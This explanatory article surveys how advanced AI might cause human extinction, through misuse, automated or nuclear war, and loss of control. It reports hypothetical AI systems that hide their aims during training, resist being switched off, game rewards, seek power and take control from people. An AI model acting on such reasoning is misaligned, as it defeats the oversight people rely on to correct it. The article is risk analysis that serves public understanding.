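# How advanced AI could cause human extinction: misuse, loss of control, and the difficulty of naming a mechanism

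## The claim that AI could kill everyone, and the question of how

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence believe that it could lead to human extinction. They worry mostly about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and much less about current systems. Researchers have argued over the idea for years. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a resignation at a leading AI company set off a public argument about whether the danger was real and what form it would take.

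On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", a charge that The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) describes at length. He also wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that Coxon never explained what anyone should do about the danger. In response to the suspicion that such warnings serve to inflate share prices, Coxon told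 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

The resignation became a larger story when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to it. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.) Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The Next Web pointed out that the 10% figure was his own estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. It also did not refer to existing models, whose risk he called low. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reported that he was worried about AI using its abilities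 to build a smarter version of itself, a process he thought was moving faster than expected.

GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how the killing would happen, and reporters soon asked. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* posed the question as "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" and described two broad paths, in which humans either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Later that month, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, asked nearly the same question in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* and sorted the usual replies into five scenarios, from the vaguest to the most precise.

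The same gap was there three years earlier. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. On the web page for the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center explained that it kept the text short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement would let them see how many experts shared that concern. The brevity also allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about the cause, the odds and the date. The statement therefore showed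 that concern was widespread among experts without specifying what exactly they were concerned about.

### Three ends under one word

People inside the AI companies often express their worry as a p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios found that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Even careful statements group extinction with other outcomes. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, backed Coxon in a personal post that referred to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and the words in brackets could cover many things. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to extinction or similarly severe outcomes, according to *Anthropic researcher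 resigns* (Nolan, 2026). The survey answer therefore contains no separate figure for extinction.

The usual distinction between these comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an existential catastrophe as one that locks humanity into a bad set of futures through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia.

Extinction means that no human is left alive. Irreversible collapse leaves survivors but no civilisation. The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* requires the collapse to be global and permanent; a global collapse that people later repair is only a global catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery. They also cite an argument that an irrecoverable collapse, though possible, is extremely unlikely.

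Permanent disempowerment is the version of Ord's dystopia discussed most often in relation to AI. Humans lose their influence over the future for good, with or without mass death. They might live comfortably under machines they can neither direct nor replace. Ord's category also includes tyrannies run by people, and the essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that some of these dystopias could come about with little or no bloodshed.

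Evidence for one of these outcomes does not carry over to the others, because each requires something more, or something different, to go wrong. A study showing that an AI-assisted attack could kill most people on Earth would be strong evidence of a possible catastrophe, but extinction would still require that no group survived anywhere, or that every surviving group later died out. A disaster that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive. Whether they could feed themselves, have children and rebuild is a question about farming, disease and geography that the study would not help answer.

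An argument can just as easily skip the step from disempowerment to death. Experiments in which AI systems evade oversight are evidence about whether people can keep control, but they do not establish what a system would do once free of control, or whether it would have any reason to kill. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board that September, distinguished losing control from dying in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He expects a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without better alignment, and writes that if that happens, "then most people could die". He presents these deaths only as a possibility, and refers to most people rather than everyone.

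The separation is useful to people who are worried about AI as well as to sceptics. In Scientific American, a scientist at the research organisation RAND described a project on whether an AI could cause human extinction. It excluded lesser catastrophes and the question of whether an AI would try. Whatever the result, such a study cannot show that humanity is safe from collapse or from losing control.

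The chance of extinction cannot be higher than the combined chance of extinction, collapse or disempowerment, but it can be much lower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance to things going "really, really badly". His estimate for extinction alone could be anywhere from zero to 25%, so the fact that his figure is larger than Hubinger's 10% doesn't necessarily mean he thinks extinction is more likely than Hubinger does.

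### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

The oldest way to divide the causes is into misuse and accident. Misuse is harm that people intentionally use AI to cause. Grey and Segerie stress that the system may work exactly as its designers meant it to. The danger lies in the person giving the instructions. An accident is harm that nobody instructed the system to cause.

Misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, falls on the accident side of that line. The makers may have specified the goal badly, or training may have produced a different one. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Hinton's warning about misalignment, which is that even with no bad actor involved, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is an intermediate aim that a system adopts because it helps with the task it was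 given.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. People often use the term to mean misalignment, which concerns a system's goals, but either can occur without the other. A misaligned system on a laboratory server with a working off switch is still under control. People could also lose control of a system that does exactly what its makers asked, if they came to depend on it too heavily to turn it off.

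That last case fits poorly under either misuse or accident, so many classifications add a third heading. Grey and Segerie call it systemic risk, meaning harm that no single actor intends and that emerges as AI becomes part of economies and governments. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a panel of experts, similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It places possible loss of control under malfunctions, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The headings overlap, since an attacker might corrupt a system's training and so cause misalignment, and commercial pressure might push a company to release a system it has not properly tested.

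### Critch and Tsimerman's decision tree

These schemes cover harms of every size, from fraud upwards. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies only scenarios of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote it in July 2025 to answer people who hear warnings about extinction and reply "But how?".

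The tree starts from one question about any imagined omnicide: was there an intent to kill behind it? If so, a further question is who held the intent. The answers give five classes, in this order:

1. nobody intended to kill;
2. a state did;
3. an institution did, such as a company;
4. individuals did, acting alone or in a small group;
5. an AI did.

Every omnicide belongs in at least one class. Some fit two, and Critch and Tsimerman put these in the earlier one. Suppose a terrorist group sets an AI to work on mass murder and the AI comes to share the aim. Both individuals and an AI then intend to kill, and they classify the case under individuals. The last class therefore includes only scenarios in which no human wanted the killing, so a count of its cases would understate how often an AI's own intentions play a part.

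A harder case is one in which someone intends to kill part of the population and almost everybody dies as a result. Critch and Tsimerman count this as intentional omnicide, borrowing the doctrine of transferred intent from the law of homicide. As they describe the doctrine, a person who sets out to commit one murder and causes mass death as collateral damage is guilty of mass murder, not manslaughter.

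This makes the intentional side of the tree much wider than the word "intentional" suggests. Their example for states is a war between automated militaries that escalates until almost nobody is left, even though no government in it wants humanity dead. Many readers would call that an accident. The words "as a result" also matter. In their story of unintentional omnicide, machines kill some protesters, but most people starve because infrastructure for machines has replaced farming. The story presumably still counts as unintentional because the starvation does not result from those killings.

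The tree is less clear about what it means for an AI to intend a death. Walsh retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence tasked with making paperclips, which turns all available matter into them, including humans, without any ill will. It intends to kill if knowingly causing death in pursuit of another goal counts as intent, but Critch and Tsimerman give no test for that. Their own story of omnicide by AI ends with machines harvesting people for building material and fuel. They class it as intentional, which suggests that they count knowingly causing death in this way as intent.

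Critch and Tsimerman offer no solutions, because someone would have to hold the power to prevent omnicide, and they did not want to take on the political question of who should. They also exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because they consider killing more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent. The five classes therefore cover every way of killing humanity but leave out other ways it could end. Since omnicide requires killing only "almost all" humans, a scenario can fit the tree and still leave survivors. The tree is complete because of the form of its questions, which does not make any branch likely, and Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as possibilities without assigning probabilities.

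### Five answers to "how?"

There are five main positions on the question. Those most worried about misuse think that AI will give states, groups or even individuals the means to kill on a vast scale, and that someone will eventually use them. Others think the greater danger is an AI that nobody controls, which would end humanity because people stood in the way of its aims or had something it could use. A third group expects a competitive economy to rely more and more on machines until it no longer keeps humans alive, without anyone setting out to kill them. Some researchers disagree with all three groups and argue that people are too numerous, scattered and adaptable for anything to kill everyone. Other critics regard the scenarios as speculation because they rest on untested assumptions and nobody has measured their probability.

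## The view that people will use AI to kill on a vast scale

People who worry most about misuse expect AI to produce powerful new knowledge and to spread expertise that few people now have. They think that as more people become able to do enormous harm, it becomes more likely that one of them will choose to do it.

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) starts from the claim that deep understanding is always dual use, meaning it serves destructive purposes as well as good ones. Relativity and quantum mechanics underlie much of modern medicine and computing, but also led to nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks something like this was nearly inevitable, because people who understand matter better can do more with it. A superintelligence would speed up understanding enormously even if it remained a tool, and he expects the harmful discoveries to come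 with the useful ones. This troubles him, since he has spent much of his career on how to make science go faster.

### Recipes for ruin

To make the danger precise, Nielsen asks readers to set AI aside and imagine an all-knowing oracle. Could it give a bright teenager a simple recipe for a device that would destroy the world, using $10,000 and a month's work, without alerting anyone? He calls such instructions "recipes for ruin". Whether one exists depends on physics and present-day technology. Whether an AI could find one is a separate question, and doubts that AI will ever have godlike powers are relevant only to that question.

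Nobody knows the answer to the first question. Nielsen thinks that destroying the world need not take a huge amount of energy. His example is Ice-9, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, an imaginary form of water that is solid at room temperature and freezes any liquid water it touches. One crystal in the sea would freeze the oceans, without a large energy source, because Ice-9 only rearranges matter that is already there. Some people reply that if Ice-9 were possible, random collisions between water molecules would have produced it long ago. Nielsen accepts that this makes a natural accident very unlikely. However, even a fairly simple structure can be too complicated for chance to have produced, and someone might still design it.

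His real-world comparison is the spread of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, when microbes evolved a new form of photosynthesis and probably poisoned much of the other life on Earth. This is decent evidence that a self-spreading process can transform a planet, but much weaker evidence that a person could start one with few resources or that it would act too fast for anyone to respond.

Nielsen lists four hopes for those who think recipes for ruin are plausible. Perhaps no such recipes exist, or AI will be unable to develop them, or its safeguards will keep people from learning them, or nobody who learns them will be both willing and able to use them.

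He has strong doubts about all four. On the first, he points out that fire and nuclear chain reactions would have sounded absurd to anyone who had never come across them, and that many imaginative scientists he has talked to find such recipes plausible. This shows that intuition is a poor guide, but not that a recipe exists.

The second hope looks stronger, partly because of Nielsen's own arguments. He expects a superintelligence to fall far short of an oracle. Some problems may be too hard even for it, and some discoveries require large and expensive equipment. Sciences that depend on accidents of history also require observation. For example, nobody could work out from physics alone that human bodies are built from DNA. AI should do best where accurate theories already exist and it can find unsuspected consequences in them. Nielsen thinks there are many such consequences, and his intuition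 is that a near-future superintelligence could find recipes for ruin.

He doubts the third hope because removing safeguards from an AI system is far easier than building them. Users soon got round the protections on early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Even if a system were perfectly safe, other people would learn from it how to build a less safe one, and falling costs would let more of them try. Governments cannot guard ideas the way they can guard the scarce materials that nuclear weapons require. On the fourth, he asks what the world would be like if mass destruction were as easy as buying a gun at Walmart.

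Any one of these hopes would be enough to prevent the disaster. If each had a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it had failed, the chance of all four failing would be about 6%. Nielsen gives no such figures. He considers "probability of doom" a misleading idea because the outcome depends on choices people have not yet made.

### More people with the means

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. He argues that secrecy would only have delayed disaster, because other physicists would have made the same discovery, and extortionists,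 nihilists and the merely curious would soon have been destroying cities. He thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent every serious crime, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems. People's motives also vary so widely that some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He considers two general remedies, far more intensive policing, which might mean constant surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks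 it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei explains why AI might increase the danger from individuals in particular. He argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that people who have one tend to lack the other. Someone with the skill to carry out a biological attack today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined character, and so has a lot to lose. There have been exceptions, such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with skilled members that killed 14 people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But such attackers are rare, and Amodei thinks contagious weapons were beyond even them.

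A powerful AI could give the same ability to someone with much less skill and reason to hold back. Amodei compares this help to technical support, with the AI guiding a person through a long process and helping when something goes wrong. How much current models help has to be measured, but his argument is mainly about future ones. He worries most about biology because an infection spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people.

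### How rare could the attackers be?

A calculation shows why people who hold this view are not reassured by the rarity of mass murderers. Suppose a million people gain the means to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. Over ten years, if nothing changes, it rises to about 63%.

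The number of capable people and the rate at which they attack are both invented figures. Only their product matters, so making either ten times larger has the same effect, but the rate is far more uncertain. The number of capable people cannot exceed the world's population, and researchers could narrow it down by testing what AI enables people of different skill levels to do. No comparable test exists for how many people would attack. The table keeps the number of capable people at a million and changes only the rate.

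| People with the means who would attack in a given year | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1% |

Bostrom finds it plausible, though he is guessing, that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. This is a share of the population, not a yearly rate, but the first row would apply if all of them acted within a year of gaining the means.

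History does not help much either. If 10,000 specialists had possessed such means for 30 years and none had used them, that would be 300,000 person-years without an attack. At the usual 95% confidence level, this would rule out only rates above about one in 100,000 per person per year. The rate in the original sum is a hundred times lower, so even a perfect record among specialists could not show whether it is too high or too low. If Amodei is right, specialists are also less likely to attack than the people AI would newly equip, and the rate would rise with the number of capable people.

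Amodei also discusses what he calls the best objection, a reason to think the rate would be very low. A biological attack could infect the attacker and is hard to aim at chosen victims. It doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people, and most of them may lack the patience for months of preparation. He considers this "very flimsy protection", because ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, have been willing to prepare for a long time, and the motive has to arise only once. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one in the few years after that.

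In this calculation, halving the number of willing attackers almost halves the yearly risk, from 9.5% to about 4.9%. Bostrom suggests that it would reduce the danger from a black ball by only 5% or 10%. His estimate is lower because he is uncertain how destructive the technology would be. If a single user could devastate civilisation, cutting the number of willing users from 8,000 to 4,000 would hardly help. If devastation took a million willing users, there would be too few both before and after the cut. Halving the number matters only in the narrow range between these cases.

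### States, companies and automated war

States already have weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people, so the concern is more that AI will make them likelier to use those weapons than that it will give them new abilities. Amodei worries much more about governments and other powerful organisations than about individual killers, but his main fear is that they will use AI to seize power. Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. An army of autonomous drones would remove that check. But most regimes want subjects to rule, so a seizure of power would primarily lead to disempowerment.

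Nuclear war could cause mass death more directly. Bostrom describes a "safe first strike" world, in which technology gives powerful states a reason to attack. Much of the Cold War's stability came from submarines, which would have survived a surprise attack and could have fired back. If submarines were easy to track, each side might think it had to strike first or be destroyed.

Bostrom presents this as a counterfactual. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke treat submarine tracking by cheap autonomous vessels as a real possibility, and they identify five other ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely. Militaries might let AI take part in launch decisions. AI could also speed up conflicts so that leaders have less time to think, cause failures in supporting systems such as electricity grids, spread large amounts of false information, or help attackers break into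 nuclear command systems. Several of these could lead to war by mistake.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union partly automated nuclear launch with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system watched for a nuclear attack and, if it lost contact with the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could instead use automation to threaten others. They gave British members of parliament and members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down. The experiment measured reactions to an imaginary crisis, but it identifies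 a reason a government might build such a dangerous system.

Maas and colleagues found little interest among states in handing launch decisions to AI, but early-warning systems are already partly automated. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that the United States is modernising its nuclear command systems at a time when AI could improve how they process and verify information. Better verification could prevent a false alarm from starting a war. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Safeguards are lagging, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026). Arms control has also weakened. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits American and Russian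 strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026).

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, war escalates automatically without nuclear weapons. Robots make countries self-sufficient, so trade gives governments less reason to keep the peace. AI takes command of fleets of tens of millions of drones. Leaders who want to look tough write "red lines" into the software, and when a drone crosses one, the other side's fleet counterattacks automatically. The counterattack crosses another line and triggers another counterattack. Leaders find the escalation hard to stop and would look weak if they tried. The machines keep fighting as populations die out, until the war has spread across the world and killed almost everyone.

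The escalation in Critch and Tsimerman's story is more plausible than the death toll. Maas and colleagues doubted that drone swarms would soon be able to kill even a million people across several regions, because manufacturers could not produce enough of them and states already had more destructive weapons. They relied partly on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 military attack drones over the next decade. That forecast is a poor guide to production now because it predates the full-scale war in Ukraine. In the story, robots have also made manufacturing much cheaper. Even so, a swarm would have to search for people everywhere, and Maas and colleagues considered nuclear weapons a far more serious route to global catastrophe.

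Critch and Tsimerman's story about institutions begins with robotics companies whose machines can mine, manufacture and build more machines without outside help. Governments feel threatened but cannot agree on laws, and employees begin looking to their companies for protection. After foreign spy drones enter one company's site, the company counterattacks abroad without permission. When its own government tries to restrain it, the company launches a secret cyberattack on that government, which discovers the source and responds with force. The precedent frightens other companies, and civil wars break out in many countries. One company secretly develops a biological weapon and a vaccine for its own staff, then releases the weapon, hoping to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most humans die.

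Nobody in this story starts out wanting to kill humanity, but it requires a long run of bad decisions and companies with the independence and military strength of states. The vaccinated employees also survive, at least at first, so the story ends in omnicide but not necessarily in extinction. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a survey of scenarios, Martin ranked war as the biggest threat among the kinds of misuse covered, because people have so often used new technologies destructively in war. Martin acknowledges that the underlying scores are based on intuition.

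### From mass killing to extinction

Hardly anyone wants every human dead, themselves included, and this is the weak point in the case. A terrorist with a cause usually wants someone left to benefit from it, and a government at war wants its own side to survive. People who fear extinction through misuse have several answers.

One argument for this view is that a few people do want to kill everyone. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals, some would-be killers want to punish humanity for genocide or environmental damage. Others want to end human suffering or make way for AI without human flaws. Some see killing everyone as the greatest possible display of power. The would-be killers rehearse in simulated worlds until they have removed the points at which a real attack would fail. Nielsen's argument about observation is a reason to doubt that this rehearsal would work, because a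 simulation can only be as good as its data, and nobody has data on a successful attack on all of humanity.

A second answer is that an attack could kill far more people than the attacker intended. Someone who wants to harm one country might release something that spreads everywhere. Amodei's most extreme example is a hypothetical engineered organism that could, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. He stresses that scientists are very uncertain whether anyone could create it and what it would do. He warns more generally that biological attacks could kill "millions or more", which is far short of extinction.

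Many separate attacks might also add up to extinction. In Bostrom's world of easy nuclear bombs, hundreds of people each destroy a city. But he thinks the destruction might end once society was too damaged for anyone to build another bomb, which would leave survivors. People would remember or rediscover how to build the bomb, so the cycle could begin again whenever civilisation recovered. Repeated collapse might permanently prevent recovery or eventually cause extinction, but that would be much slower and less certain than the original attacks.

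Bostrom's main hypothesis does not require extinction. It counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, and he defines a separate version for existential catastrophe. As a rough guess, he thinks that if a new technology let an average person kill at least a million people, it might be about equally likely that the most one person could kill was a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That would give extinction a one in five chance. He treats killing everyone as one more step up the scale, but it requires more than the very destructive weapon that could kill a billion people, because it means reaching every isolated group and every person who happens to be resistant.

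The earlier calculation shows how much the chance of extinction depends on the share of successful attacks that kill everyone. Suppose the chance of an attack is 9.5% a year and one attack in ten succeeds. If one in five successful attacks kills everyone, the chance of extinction is about one in 500 a year. If only one in 10,000 does, the chance is about one in a million a year.

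## The view that an uncontrolled AI would end humanity

People who worry most about loss of control expect developers to build very capable AI systems whose aims differ from the developers' own. They think these systems will take power, because power helps with almost any aim, and that humans won't survive for long afterwards. This argument avoids the weak point in the case for misuse, since it doesn't require any human to want everyone dead, but it depends heavily on the aims of future AI systems.

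Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument in a form that readers can check premise by premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a much bolder case to the general public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their thesis, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes, is that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. Carlsmith at first put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The blogger Scott Alexander is between the two camps, with estimates of extinction by AI that range from one in five to one in three, according to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

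The numbers measure different things. Carlsmith's argument ends with humans permanently losing power, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares, like Alexander, are talking about death.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. He argues that by 2070:

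1. it will be possible and affordable to build such systems;
2. people will have strong incentives to build and use them;
3. it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to use;
4. some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total;
5. this will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power;
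6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities multiply. If all six were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 61% to give a total of 5%, and about 68% to give a total of 10%. A modest change in each probability can therefore double the total, and Carlsmith calls his own estimate "highly-unstable".

The argument doesn't require a single AI to rule the world or to become vastly more intelligent overnight. Carlsmith points out that no one person or government rules the world today, but chimpanzees still have no say in what humans do with it. Many AI systems could compete with one another and still leave people just as powerless.

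### Why an AI would take control

Developers shape an AI's aims through training rather than writing them in line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system attempts a task and receives a reward signal, and the training process adjusts it to earn more reward next time. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward may be a poor measure of what the designers want. One system in a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect points over and over and never tried to win the race. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson even when the reward is right. Another system, trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, learned to pick up shields and kept collecting them in places where there were no monsters.

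Mistakes like these are harmless and easy to see. The fear is that a more capable system would recognise that it was in training and hide its real aims until it had more freedom. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this awareness as a separate precondition of the danger. Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term aims might behave well for years after its release, because defiance would not yet be worth the risk of getting caught.

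A mistaken aim leads to a struggle for power only if power would help the AI achieve that aim. The instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom and others have defended, is that a few intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, are useful for a very wide range of final aims. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI that only wants to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers. It could not prove anything once switched off, so it would also have a reason to prevent that.

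There are exceptions, such as an AI that wants to do nothing and so has no use for money. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that an AI also needs long-term aims before it has much reason to transform the world. If it cares only about finishing a job this afternoon, a plan that takes ten years to work is useless to it. An AI could also have reason not to improve itself, because it might be no better than its makers at controlling the aims of a more capable successor.

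The thesis is about the range of possible aims, but people's safety depends on the aims that real training methods produce, and Bales and colleagues think both sides should pay more attention to those. If training reliably gives AI systems modest or short-lived aims, the thesis could be true but have little practical importance.

If an AI did seek power, it could respond to each attempt to stop it, unlike earlier dangerous technologies. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, Carlsmith writes, but it isn't trying to spread. He describes sources of power that an AI might use, including money, computers, hacking, social influence, paid or deceived human helpers, and automated factories. Copies of the system might also cooperate better than groups of people. Bales and colleagues add that people may hand over power because AI is useful, for example by letting it control military drones.

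Carlsmith does not think an AI that seeks power would necessarily get it. The world it faced would have better defences than today's, including other AI systems that still did what people asked. Smaller failures might come first and lead to recalls, new laws or international bans. He notes that countries have held back from human cloning and, after accidents, from nuclear power. These corrections could fail if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from early failures. They could also fail if safe systems cost more or worked less well than risky ones, because careful developers would then fall behind.

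### From control to death

None of Carlsmith's six premises is about people dying. For his conclusion to lead to extinction, an AI must also have a reason to kill people, or at least no reason to keep them alive. There are three main explanations of why an AI would kill people or let them die.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is about resources. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, they write that the most likely outcome of a rush to superintelligence is that the AI consumes the Earth in pursuit of some end. Like the paperclip-making AI in Bostrom's example, it would bear people no ill will, but it could find other uses for the land they live on and the energy and materials they depend on.

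An AI might also kill people to remove rivals, since people could try to shut it down or build a second superintelligence with different aims. In the scenario AI 2027, which Alexander co-wrote, the AI exterminates people once it finds them "too much of an impediment".

The third possibility is that humans die as a side effect of what AI systems do. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) explains the book using the example of chimpanzees, which humans have nearly driven extinct without meaning to. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023) suggests that clean air, clean water or a stable climate might get in the way of the machines' operations, or that a war between superintelligences might leave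 the Earth uninhabitable.

The argument that an AI would kill people out of fear of rivals has a timing problem. While people can still threaten an AI, it probably depends on them to run power stations and make computer chips, so killing them would destroy the AI too. By the time robots can do all that work, people may be too weak to threaten it. In between, there could be a dangerous period when the AI no longer needs people but still fears them, and this period could last longer because people might build a rival AI. Even then, the AI might monitor or confine people instead of killing them. Carlsmith lists all three methods.

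Resource use and side effects could end humanity even if the AI had nothing to fear from people, but this would require its industry to keep growing. Chimpanzees survive partly because humans have not used all of their habitat, and an AI that stopped expanding might also leave people somewhere to live. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore requires an AI that could always achieve its aims a little better with more resources. This is plausible if the aim is to prove as many theorems as possible, but less plausible if it is something the AI could finish.

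### Reasons it might spare people

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. It shows that trade would be worthwhile while both parties exist, but not that the weaker one would earn enough to live on or that the stronger one would let it stay. This limits its use to people who hope that humans would be useful to a superintelligence as workers or trading partners, who often appeal to it. Suppose the people on a piece of land make goods worth 10 to the AI, while machines on the same land would make goods worth 1,000. The AI gains more by trading with the people than by leaving them idle, but far more by replacing them. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares make the general point that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

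The size of the universe wouldn't protect people either if an AI didn't care about them at all. The AI would start out on Earth and need materials to build anything elsewhere, so sparing the planet would be a real sacrifice in the early years. Once it could use all of the Sun's output, it might lose very little by leaving people their sunlight, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of that output. But it would have no reason to accept even that small loss.

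Much therefore depends on whether an AI would care about people a little or not at all. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is unlikely to care even a little. Grace is more hopeful, at least about systems trained on human behaviour. She responds to the argument that human values are fragile because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. In her view, a human face is fragile in the same sense, since it looks wrong without a nose, but image generators almost never leave out the nose. They learn from many examples and make small errors, whereas a person writing down all human values from memory would probably miss something. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, it might differ from people about as much as they differ from one another.

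Grace accepts that this hope could fail if a system only pretended to share human values during training, because its real aims could then be almost anything. But an AI would not have to share all human values to let people live. Carlsmith suggests that developers might remove an AI's tendency to harm people directly but leave it seeking power in other ways. People could then lose control of the future but survive.

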